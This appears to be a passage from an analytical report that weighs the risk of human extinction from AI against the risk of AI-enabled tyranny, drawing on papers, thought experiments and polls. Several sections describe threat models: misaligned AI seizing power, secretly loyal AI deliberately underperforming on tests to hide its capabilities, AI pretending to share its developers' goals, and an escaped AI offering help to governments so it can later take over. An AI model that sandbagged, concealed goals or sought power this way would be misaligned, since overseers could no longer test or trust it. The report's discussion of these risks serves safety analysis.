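This formula is MacAskill's product of Surviving and Flourishing, written in different symbols. It shows how much a safety measure can raise the risk of tyranny before it does more harm than good. Halving extinction risk from 20% to 10% is worthwhile as long as *c* stays below 33% if *v* = 0, or below 44% if *v* = 0.5. The term in square brackets is the average value of survival, which at *c* = 25% is negative only if *v* is below −3.

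The percentages for Central and Several are totals, so they already include this effect. About 21% of the surviving futures under Central are tyrannies, compared with 9% under Several. But changing one column also changes the other. If a breakthrough halved Central's extinction risk to 2.5% and did nothing else, its tyranny risk would rise by about half a percentage point.

### Alignment and misuse

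Success in controlling AI may raise the chance of tyranny. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma. A misaligned AI with abilities far beyond ours might take over, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AI pursues the goals of the people it is aligned with, who might use it to take over instead. This kind of misuse seems to require some success at alignment, because an owner can't use an AI to build a dictatorship if it ignores instructions.

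They consider two objections to the claim that misaligned AI is dangerous. The first is that extreme power might bring an AI little benefit over a moderate amount. They reply that a sufficiently superior AI could take over with very little effort. The second is that an AI might act on a bundle of learned habits rather than pursue one goal relentlessly. They reply that habits which served its goals in training could include seeking power. But they think some misaligned systems might be less dangerous than others, such as those whose goals have built-in limits.

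The danger of aligned AI depends on whose goals it serves. An AI that serves a small group has no goals that protect everyone else, but alignment need not help a tyrant if the AI serves everyone whose interests matter morally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore reject the view that alignment must increase misuse, and examine what particular alignment methods do in practice.

| Method | Likely effect on misuse |
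|---|---|
| Training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape a model's behaviour | A more helpful and honest model is also more useful to a criminal. Training it to refuse harmful requests works against this, but a little further training can undo the refusals. |
| Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to make it, say, more honest | The same technique can make a model less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so it is mainly useful to designers and thieves. |
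| Corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction | Whoever controls the AI can also give it new goals. |
| Robustness, which keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | It gives nobody a direct new way to misuse the model, and could stop users from tricking it. But a mistake in the original goals might be harder to fix. |
| Goals with built-in limits | They may give the AI less reason to seek power without giving anyone more control over it. |

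An AI might share only its owner's present goals, or it might keep following those goals as they change. The second kind is more useful to a plotter, who can't carry out a long plan if the AI stops cooperating halfway. It is also less likely to drift into misalignment. Partial alignment could combine both dangers if people controlled an AI well enough to cause one catastrophe with it but not well enough to prevent it from taking over.

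Designers could in principle make an AI that accepts correction but refuses to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists they are legal. They expect people to be reluctant to trust machines with such judgements, especially when the law is unclear. A leader with a better AI adviser might also find a legal argument that the military systems would accept. If an AI can refuse its commander, a mistake in its judgement may be harder to correct. The trade-off between keeping AI correctable and preventing its use in a coup is therefore hard to avoid, though requiring several independent people to approve corrections reduces it.

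Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative because they examine only a few methods, mostly used on language models far weaker than the AI they worry about. They also define misuse more broadly than tyranny. A user who got an aligned AI to design a biological weapon might cause extinction, so better alignment could raise extinction risk in one way while lowering it in another. Their argument is a good reason to expect *c* to rise when alignment improves, but not to expect a rise from 25% to 40% rather than to 27%. At 27%, the safety measure in the example would be a gain at any *v* above about −1.3.

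### Are the dangers of a race independent?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. They count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They argue that alignment removes only the first risk, so a country that wins the race with an aligned AI is still not safe.

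Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the five risks independent. If each has a 10% chance (an invented figure), the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%. It would be 50% if no two could happen together, and only 10% if they always happened together. They say in a footnote that some of the risks may be anti-correlated, because learning that misaligned AI is unlikely to take over may make misuse more likely. Anti-correlation would strengthen their argument by raising the chance of at least one catastrophe.

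Positive correlation is a bigger problem for the claim of independence. According to the paper, the five risks rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. But misuse on the scale it describes and a preventive war both depend on AGI giving, or seeming to give, its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. If governments learned that it didn't, both risks would fall. The paper later gives reasons to doubt that a race would produce such an advantage, including that a rival could steal or copy the leader's models.

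Racing is also a shared cause, which makes the risks rise and fall together. Suppose a race has a 50% chance of happening, and each of the five catastrophes has an 18% chance in a race and a 2% chance otherwise. Each still has a 10% chance on average, but the chance of at least one is 36%, compared with 41% if the risks were independent. That chance is 63% in a race and less than 10% without one.

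So assuming independence exaggerates the total risk in this example, but the case against racing still holds. It only requires that racing makes most of the catastrophes more likely, and if racing is a strong cause they share, that is a good reason to stop it. Racing's effect on the risk of tyranny alone is less certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage requires some group of people to stay in control of the AI. A race reckless enough to make losing control very likely might therefore prevent a lasting human tyranny, but only by raising the risk of extinction.

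### Causes that raise both risks

Racing gives safety researchers less time to study each generation of AI systems before a more capable one replaces it, which mainly raises extinction risk. It also puts pressure on armies to deploy AI before anyone has worked out whose orders it should refuse, which mainly raises the risk of a coup.

Secrecy can also raise both risks. A company in a race hides its research from competitors, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice either a misaligned system or a plot by executives. Davidson and colleagues warn that a secretly loyal AI could deliberately do badly on tests to hide what it can do for its owner. A company may also keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities from the public for safety, but this leaves those abilities with the few people who can still use it.

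Hidden loyalties are very close to a problem that alignment researchers already study, which is that training might accidentally produce an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. With a hidden loyalty, someone deliberately trains the AI to pretend. In both cases, inspectors have to find a goal that the AI conceals, and a flawed system may help to build its successors. Grey and Segerie add that misuse can cause misalignment by corrupting the training process. An executive who trains an AI to deceive auditors might therefore end up with one that also deceives the executive.

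Poor security can raise both risks, but it can also make tyranny harder to establish. A thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and an insider could tamper with its training, either of which would make both extinction and tyranny more likely. Yet theft also spreads power, because a rival that can steal the leading model is harder to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 would stop the best-resourced state attackers. Better security would reduce the danger from reckless thieves and from plotters inside the company, but it might increase the danger from a leader whose rivals could no longer catch up, so it protects freedom only if it also restrains the people in charge.

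Automation may be the deepest cause the two risks share. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Even cruel societies have depended on people, and have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic needs. Automation would end that dependence, which would make tyranny easier to maintain and open a slow route to extinction that doesn't require a tyrant.

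### Measures that lower both

The two risks have overlapping causes, so their remedies overlap too. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits to check whether anyone has given an AI a secret loyalty, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring of those systems' activity, and security against insiders who might tamper with training. They think all of these would also help against an AI takeover. Fear of coups might also persuade governments to slow AI development when fear of misaligned AI has not.

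Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also find that social measures often reduce both dangers, or at least don't increase one while reducing the other. Their examples include outside risk assessments with full access to the models, clear liability for harm, and anything that makes an AI race less intense. They expect social measures to have more influence on misuse than on a sudden AI takeover. Laws and institutions can still affect what people do with a powerful AI, but probably not what a hostile superintelligence does after its release.

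A more cynical reader of the coup post suggested that leaders who take the threat of coups seriously may respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, or by racing harder so that any coup favors their side. An audit by the head of state's friends could still find a misaligned goal in an AI, but might overlook a loyalty to the head of state. Such an audit would lower the risk of extinction but leave the main route to tyranny open.

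Independent auditors are harder to find if there is only one leading project. Davidson and colleagues note that nobody else may have the expertise to inspect its models, and that the army and the civil service would depend on a single supplier. This drawback of Central could affect extinction risk as well as tyranny, because a flaw in the supplier's models would be present wherever they were used.

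The effect of dividing control over AI depends on how it is done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and puts more weight on whether others can hold the users to account and contest their decisions. To take invented figures, suppose ten organisations hold an AI that could cause extinction, and each has an independent 1% chance of using it that way. If any of them can act alone, the chance of extinction is 9.6%. If two have to agree, it falls to about 0.4%. Both arrangements prevent one person from ruling, but requiring agreement also guards against recklessness. The calculation assumes that the organisations decide independently, which would not be true of organisations under the same political pressure.

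Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is division of the first kind. It lets independent researchers study the model's safety and stops a few companies from keeping its capabilities to themselves, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the two risks probably trade off here in some realistic situations. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies share access to their best systems with several outside groups, which would not require giving them the weights.

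A measure that lowers both extinction risk and the chance of tyranny among survivors can still raise the overall risk of tyranny. In the original example, suppose a measure cuts extinction risk from 20% to 10% and the chance of tyranny among survivors from 25% to 23%. The overall risk of tyranny rises from 20% to 20.7% because humanity is more likely to survive. The measure is still an improvement unless *v* is below about −13.

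### When one disaster leads to the other

A failed coup could end in extinction. Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup analysis, thinks anyone attempting a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI, because most of the people who might otherwise supervise it would oppose the plot. Davidson and colleagues mention that a plotter might release an AI to seek power on its own and hand that power back afterwards, which the AI might not do.

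A misaligned AI could also offer to help would-be tyrants. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that an escaped AI might send copies of itself to foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted might believe it was in charge until the AI no longer needed it. Under this report's definitions, that would be an AI takeover rather than a tyranny, because the human rulers would never have had lasting control.

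This makes preventing coups more valuable than the figures for tyranny alone suggest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone attempts an AI-enabled coup. Half of the attempts lead to entrenched tyranny, a fifth to an AI takeover that kills everyone, and the rest fail and leave a free future. Preventing all attempts would remove 5 percentage points of tyranny risk and 2 of extinction risk. At *v* = 0.5, that would be worth accepting up to 4.5 points of extinction risk from other causes, compared with 2.5 if coups never led to extinction. (These figures are invented too.)

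Other emergencies can lead to tyranny. A war might prompt an army to deploy AI without proper checks, and a pandemic or natural disaster might give a head of state emergency powers and a reason to use AI to enforce them. A disaster that kills millions but falls far short of extinction could therefore deprive humanity of most of its future. Preventing pandemics and wars would reduce the risk of tyranny as well as extinction.

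A successful coup might instead prevent extinction. A reader of the coup post argued that a coup might be the best thing that could happen to humanity if it ends the race that makes AI takeover likely and if rule by a few people is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. On a scale where a good future is worth 1 and AI takeover 0, tyranny would then be worth 0.9. If AI would otherwise take over in 20% of futures, the present course is worth 0.8, so the coup looks like an improvement.

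Finnveden agrees that AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup, but for a reason that undermines the reader's conclusion. If AI systems seized a country and then handed it to the person who gave the orders, alignment was probably already going well. The coup would therefore mostly replace futures without an AI takeover. If the chance of takeover without the coup was only 4%, the coup would lower expected value from 0.96 to 0.9.

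Another participant in the discussion doubted that a coup would show so much about alignment. A misaligned AI might keep a convenient human figurehead for years. A race between countries could also continue after a coup in one of them. Finnveden thinks a new ruler with a large lead could probably end the international race too, but accepts that this wouldn't work if the race was close. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI. They would then have to subdue nuclear-armed countries, so a tyrant's rise could be the most dangerous period.

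### Would a tyranny make later extinction less likely?

Suppose the regime survives this period and controls the world. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) gives the best-known reason to think it could protect humanity. It holds that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world develops much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from household materials, because someone would eventually do it.

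Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A world tyrant would already have the power to watch every laboratory, ban dangerous research and end arms races between states.

The earlier formula for *v* assumed that the yearly risk of extinction, *d*, is the same under tyranny and freedom. If a permanent tyranny has a different yearly risk, *k*, it lasts 1/*k* years on average instead of 1/*d*. With *q* again the value of a year of tyranny compared with a free year,

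*v* = *q* × *d*/*k*

| Yearly extinction risk under tyranny | *v* if *q* = 0.3 | *v* if *q* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the risk under freedom | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| The same | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Half the risk under freedom | 0.60 | −0.20 |

A safer tyranny lasts longer, which is better if life under it is better than nothing and worse if life under it is worse than nothing. In the first case, a modest difference in safety can change the choice of strategy. At *q* = 0.3, a regime that cuts the yearly risk by 28% has a *v* of about 0.417, the value at which Central and Several tie.

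A ruler who can prevent dangerous research can also order it. Free scientists might expose an error that a tyrant's staff, or AI systems trained to agree with him, would not point out. A flaw shared by every copy of the regime's AI could be fatal, because no independent country would be left to notice it or recover from it. Herd's honest AI adviser would help with ordinary mistakes, but only if it was in fact honest and the ruler listened. If a tyrant controlled only part of the world, there would also be a danger of war.

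The comparison also depends on how safe a free future would be. Carlsmith's calculation about delay assumed that safe superintelligence would eliminate the other risks of catastrophe. With such help, free societies might detect black balls without a tyrant, in which case *k* could hardly be much lower than *d*. Policing can also be strong without being unchecked. The vulnerable world hypothesis supports letting inspectors enter any laboratory, but it gives no reason to make them impossible to dismiss.

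Its supporters might reply that only a temporary emergency regime could act quickly enough. Carlsmith gives a figure of 0.1% for the yearly risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI. If every such catastrophe caused extinction and the danger disappeared after a century, a free civilisation would have about a 90.5% chance of surviving the century. A regime that eliminated the risk and then gave up power would save the remaining 9.5% of the long-run future and lose only a century of freedom. But if it had a 10% chance of never giving up power, and life under it was worth nothing, the expected loss would slightly exceed the gain. An emergency regime is therefore worth the risk only if it is almost certain to end, and it would have to use AI in ways that make this less certain.

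### Evidence that changes both estimates

If new research showed that AI systems reliably do what their owners want, extinction would become less likely and tyranny more likely. Evidence that AI systems escape control would have the opposite effect on both, since a dictator would have trouble controlling them too. Someone who cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as evidence of a high extinction risk cannot consistently assume that a would-be tyrant's AI will obey perfectly.

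Other evidence moves both estimates in the same direction. If a company ignores a warning from its auditors, both a misaligned system and a hidden loyalty are more likely to go unnoticed. The participant who disagreed with Finnveden similarly argued that a successful coup would show that the world had failed to take precautions that almost everyone should want, some of which also protect against AI takeover. A coup would therefore be evidence both that AI is obedient and that institutions are careless, and it is hard to judge in advance which matters more.

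People's reactions to evidence can also change the risks. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made deterrence look safer than it is. After a good test result, people might lower their estimate of extinction risk and then abandon the precautions that kept the risk low.

If *v* and each strategy's total risks are known, none of these correlations affects the expected value, because the formula uses only the totals. But *v* is uncertain too, and the same facts about AI may affect both how likely a tyranny is and how bad it would be. Suppose AI enforcers are equally likely to turn out reliable or unreliable. If they are reliable, Central has a 36% risk of tyranny, and the regime probably lasts forever, so *v* is 0.2. If they are unreliable, the risk is 4%, and the regime probably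 ends in freedom one day, so *v* is 0.8. Central's total risk of tyranny is still 20%.

Nine in ten of the tyrannies happen when the enforcers are reliable, so the correct average of the two values is 0.26. If Several's 8% risk splits in the same proportion, Several is better. (The split and the values are invented.) Using the unweighted average, 0.5, would favour Central. Anyone who estimates the chance of tyranny and its badness separately, and then multiplies them, will make this mistake whenever the most likely tyrannies are also the most durable.

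Dependence also matters for cautious decision rules. The maxmin expected utility calculation assumed that in a strategy's worst case, both risks were at the top of their ranges. If the main uncertainty is whether people can control AI, the forecasts with the highest extinction risk should have the lowest tyranny risk, and vice versa. At low values of *v*, Central's worst case is then 2% extinction and 40% tyranny, and Several's is 30% extinction and 4% tyranny, so the break-even value of *v* falls from about 0.286 to 0.222. If the main uncertainty is instead how careless people will be, both risks can be high together, and the original worst case stands.

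## Who may impose these risks on everyone else

Any company or government that chose between Central and Several would be choosing for 8 billion people, most of whom would have no say. The calculations so far treat the decision-maker as an impartial judge of what is best for humanity. Even a strategy that is best by that standard could wrong the people who have to live with it.

People resent even much smaller risks when strangers impose them. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes how residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Google's self-driving cars, slashed their tyres and waved guns at them in 2018. Google was testing the cars as taxis on public streets, and one resident's ten-year-old son had narrowly escaped a collision.

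Requiring everyone's consent would not work, because one refusal among 8 billion people would be enough to block any strategy, including doing nothing, which has its own risks. A weaker test is whether the decision-maker could justify the choice to each person.

### Justifying a risk before or after the outcome

Under contractualism, in the form that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon made famous, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh one person's serious loss.

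Contractualists disagree about whether to assess people's complaints by what each person can expect before anyone knows the outcome (*ex ante*) or by what eventually happens to them (*ex post*). A vaccine might save a million children from losing a hand but kill one of them at random. Ex ante, each child swaps a certain injury for a one in a million chance of death, which seems easy to justify. Ex post, one child will die, and that child's complaint is stronger than the complaint any other child would have about losing a hand.

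The ex post answer looks too strict, but the ex ante view awkwardly makes permissibility depend on whether anyone knows who will die. If a test identified the child who would die, that child would have a decisive complaint and the vaccine would become impermissible, although the same number of children would die. A government could keep the programme permissible by not running the test. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should adopt the ex post view.

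The two views treat extinction much alike because everyone dies, whereas a tyranny has favourites and victims. Suppose, using invented figures, that 999 in 1,000 subjects would live 80% as well as free people, and the ruler would torture the other one, whose life would be as bad as a free life is good. Before anyone knows who the victims are, tyranny is worth about 0.8 to each person, where a free life is worth 1, so everyone has better prospects under Central, by 0.91 to 0.86.

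Judged after the fact (ex post), a torture victim has lost 2 compared with a free life, and someone who dies in an extinction has lost 1. If we multiply each complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, the strongest complaint against Central is 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 and the strongest against Several is 0.08 × 2 = 0.16, so Several is easier to justify. Without the discount for probability, the two strategies would be equally objectionable, since either could produce a torture victim.

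Even the ex ante view can conflict with expected value if people already know that their prospects differ. Suppose *v* is 0.7 for nine people in ten and −0.5 for the tenth, who belongs to a group that the likely ruler hates. The average *v* is 0.58, which favours Central. But Central worsens the prospects of each member of the hated group by 0.11 and improves everyone else's by only 0.034. A contractualist would choose Several, however large the majority.

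*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third view, which discounts complaints about a possible harm when the risk is objective, but not when people merely don't know whether the harm will occur. A tossed coin involves objective risk while it is in the air, but not once it has landed under someone's hand, even if nobody has looked. Much of the danger from AI resembles the landed coin, because a training method either has a fatal flaw or it doesn't, and a future ruler's hatreds may already be fixed. On this view, a developer can't weaken people's complaints much by pointing out that it didn't know.

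The comparison with everyday risks, such as driving, is also weak because those risks are usually justified partly by the compensation victims can get. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims should receive it. With AI the problem is more practical, because no court could make those responsible pay after extinction or under an entrenched tyranny.

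### Living under a kind master

Republican political philosophy gives a different reason to object to Central. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) takes from Roman thought the idea that a free person can make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever anyone else wants. A slave lacked this freedom even if the master was permissive. Republican philosophers call subjection to a master's unchecked power *domination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tyrants' power over their subjects among the standard examples and notes that domination comes in degrees.

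*Friendly AI will still be our master* argues that even a superintelligence that wished us well would make us unfree if it could interfere in our choices without regard to our interests, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets." The same reasoning applies to a kind human ruler who controls an obedient superintelligence.

The value of *v* can already include the loss of freedom under a tyranny. But it leaves out the domination in Central's *free* futures, where everyone lives at the mercy of a single project until it chooses to share power it could have kept. At *v* = 0.5, Central leads by 0.01, and that lead disappears if this period reduces the value of each free future by more than about 1.3%. For someone with 40 years to live, 1.3% is about six months, so six years that were each a tenth worse would be enough to erase the lead. Over a million-year future, the same loss would be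 negligible.

Some republicans might say that this calculation misses the point, because nobody may dominate others, whatever the benefits. On that view, Central would be wrong even at *v* = 0.9. Not everyone gives domination so much importance. Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit's essay responds, sympathises with republicanism but has challenged the role it gives to freedom from domination in deciding what the state should do for its citizens.

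Another reply is that death also ends a person's freedom, so someone who cares only about freedom should choose the strategy with the better chance of a free future. Like Kavka's rule, this is equivalent to setting *v* at 0, so *v* already covers it. This reasoning favours Several here, but it would favour Central, by 75% to 74%, if Several's extinction risk were 18%.

A republican can argue that domination is a separate wrong from extinction risk, since an asteroid might kill us all without dominating anyone. But a company that can risk everyone's lives and answers to nobody already dominates us, because its power over us is unchecked, and under Several there might be five such companies. The republican argument therefore supports outside checks on AI developers under both strategies. It counts against Central mainly because a single project would be harder to check.

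### When any one actor can go ahead

If several companies can each release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many harmful decisions even if everyone is honest and wants what is best for the world.

Suppose a release would have a true value of −1, so it would do harm. Each company's estimate of that value includes a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A company then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the release would do good. If *N* companies judge independently and each has a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

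1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

which is 58% for five companies and 82% for ten.

Vetoes cause the opposite problem. If every company must agree, one pessimistic company can block a beneficial release, much as one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. The table applies the same model to different decision rules, for a harmful release worth −1 and a beneficial one worth +1.

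| Who decides | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release does not |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five | 3% | 3% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

A single project is much less likely than five unchecked companies to release something harmful, which favours Central. But requiring a majority vote among the five companies reduces the risk further, without anyone having to own all the AI. The advantage of voting shrinks if the companies rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes.

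Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They can follow it by sharing their evidence, or by each asking what the decision to act would be worth if everyone else were more pessimistic. In one version of the model, an actor who knows that three others could also act should go ahead only if its own estimate of the action's value is above 1, rather than above 0.

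The unilateralist's curse could also produce a tyrant. Suppose five groups could each seize control of AI to save humanity from extinction. The group most afraid of extinction, or most confident of its own kindness, might do so even if the other four thought tyranny was worse.

Fear of a tyrant can have the same effect. Bostrom and colleagues describe how, in 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

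### Estimates that suit the estimator

Rotblat had no stake in the answer, but many people who argue about AI strategy do. Someone who expects to run a single project has a reason to exaggerate how likely competing projects are to cause extinction, and someone who profits from fast development has a reason to exaggerate how likely restraint is to end in tyranny. Future rulers may also overrate *v*, since they expect to rule well and would not be subjects themselves.

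Small exaggerations can change the choice. At *v* = 0.3, Several is slightly better than Central, but overstating Several's extinction risk as 14% instead of 12% makes Central look better. At *v* = 0.5, Central is slightly better, but overstating its tyranny risk as 23% instead of 20% makes Several look better. Honest experts disagree by far more than this, so nobody could detect such a bias from the estimate alone.

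Some evidence suggests that people's interests and opinions correlate. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group it listed. However, respondents could support more than one approach, and these workers most favoured heavily regulated development.

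In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues compared how 118 AI researchers and 396 American voters rated AI's risks in October 2023. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the researchers did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers were playing down risks they might be causing or the voters were overreacting to frightening topics.

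Self-interest may not be the main explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. Their ignorance could explain their lack of worry, but it could also be that people who are already worried choose to study safety.

People who stand to gain from a strategy can still estimate its risks correctly, and those with the most to gain often have the best information. It is fairer to judge them by whether they would accept their own argument if someone else benefited than by their motives. A chief executive who says that only a single project can prevent extinction should be willing to let a competitor run it. People who oppose restraint because they fear tyranny should worry just as much about the power of the company that wins the race.

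### How the public ranks the dangers

Most people think extinction would be bad, but not uniquely bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to 1,251 people in Britain, asking them to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. In the control group, only 23% of those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, thought the difference between the second and third was bigger than the difference between the first and second.

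The share rose to 50% among participants reminded of long-term consequences, and to 77% among those told that survivors would eventually enjoy a utopia. In an American sample of 855, the three figures were 19%, 39% and 67%. How bad people think extinction is depends heavily on the future they think it would prevent. No group in the study read about a future under tyranny, but the pattern suggests that such a group would have judged extinction less bad.

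*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of 185 American participants and 70% of 143 Chinese participants thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% among the Americans and 15% among the Chinese. In the American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Surveys that ask about only one risk can therefore overstate how highly people prioritize it.

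In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, 66% said the same of loss of control, and 65% of concentration of power in whoever creates it. These figures are too close to rank the three dangers. The institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, later polled 1,004 likely voters on pairs of opposing statements for *AI Principles* (2026). Respondents preferred a statement beginning "AI must not create monopolies or concentrate control in a few hands" to one arguing against penalising companies for their size, by 69% to 16%. They also preferred keeping AI under human control to giving it more independence, by 77% to 11%.

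Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to a direct comparison in September, finding that 52% of American adults worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. But the first answer covers terrorists as well as tyrants, and 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Experts are divided too. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick the three AI risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities.

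None of these surveys asked people how much extinction risk they would accept to avoid tyranny. The nearest precedent is from the Cold War crisis over Berlin, when Gallup asked people in Britain, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time called the question loaded and reported that 31% chose Red, 21% preferred nuclear war and 48% refused to answer.

Americans have clearer views on who should decide. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 82% of 1,007 likely voters thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. The voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the 2023 comparison, more than half of both voters and researchers wanted treaties and international organisations to manage AI's risks, while about 26% of voters and 15% of researchers would leave this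 to technology companies.

These polls do not establish consent, because Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk and a contractualist would not let even a worldwide majority waive a minority's complaints.
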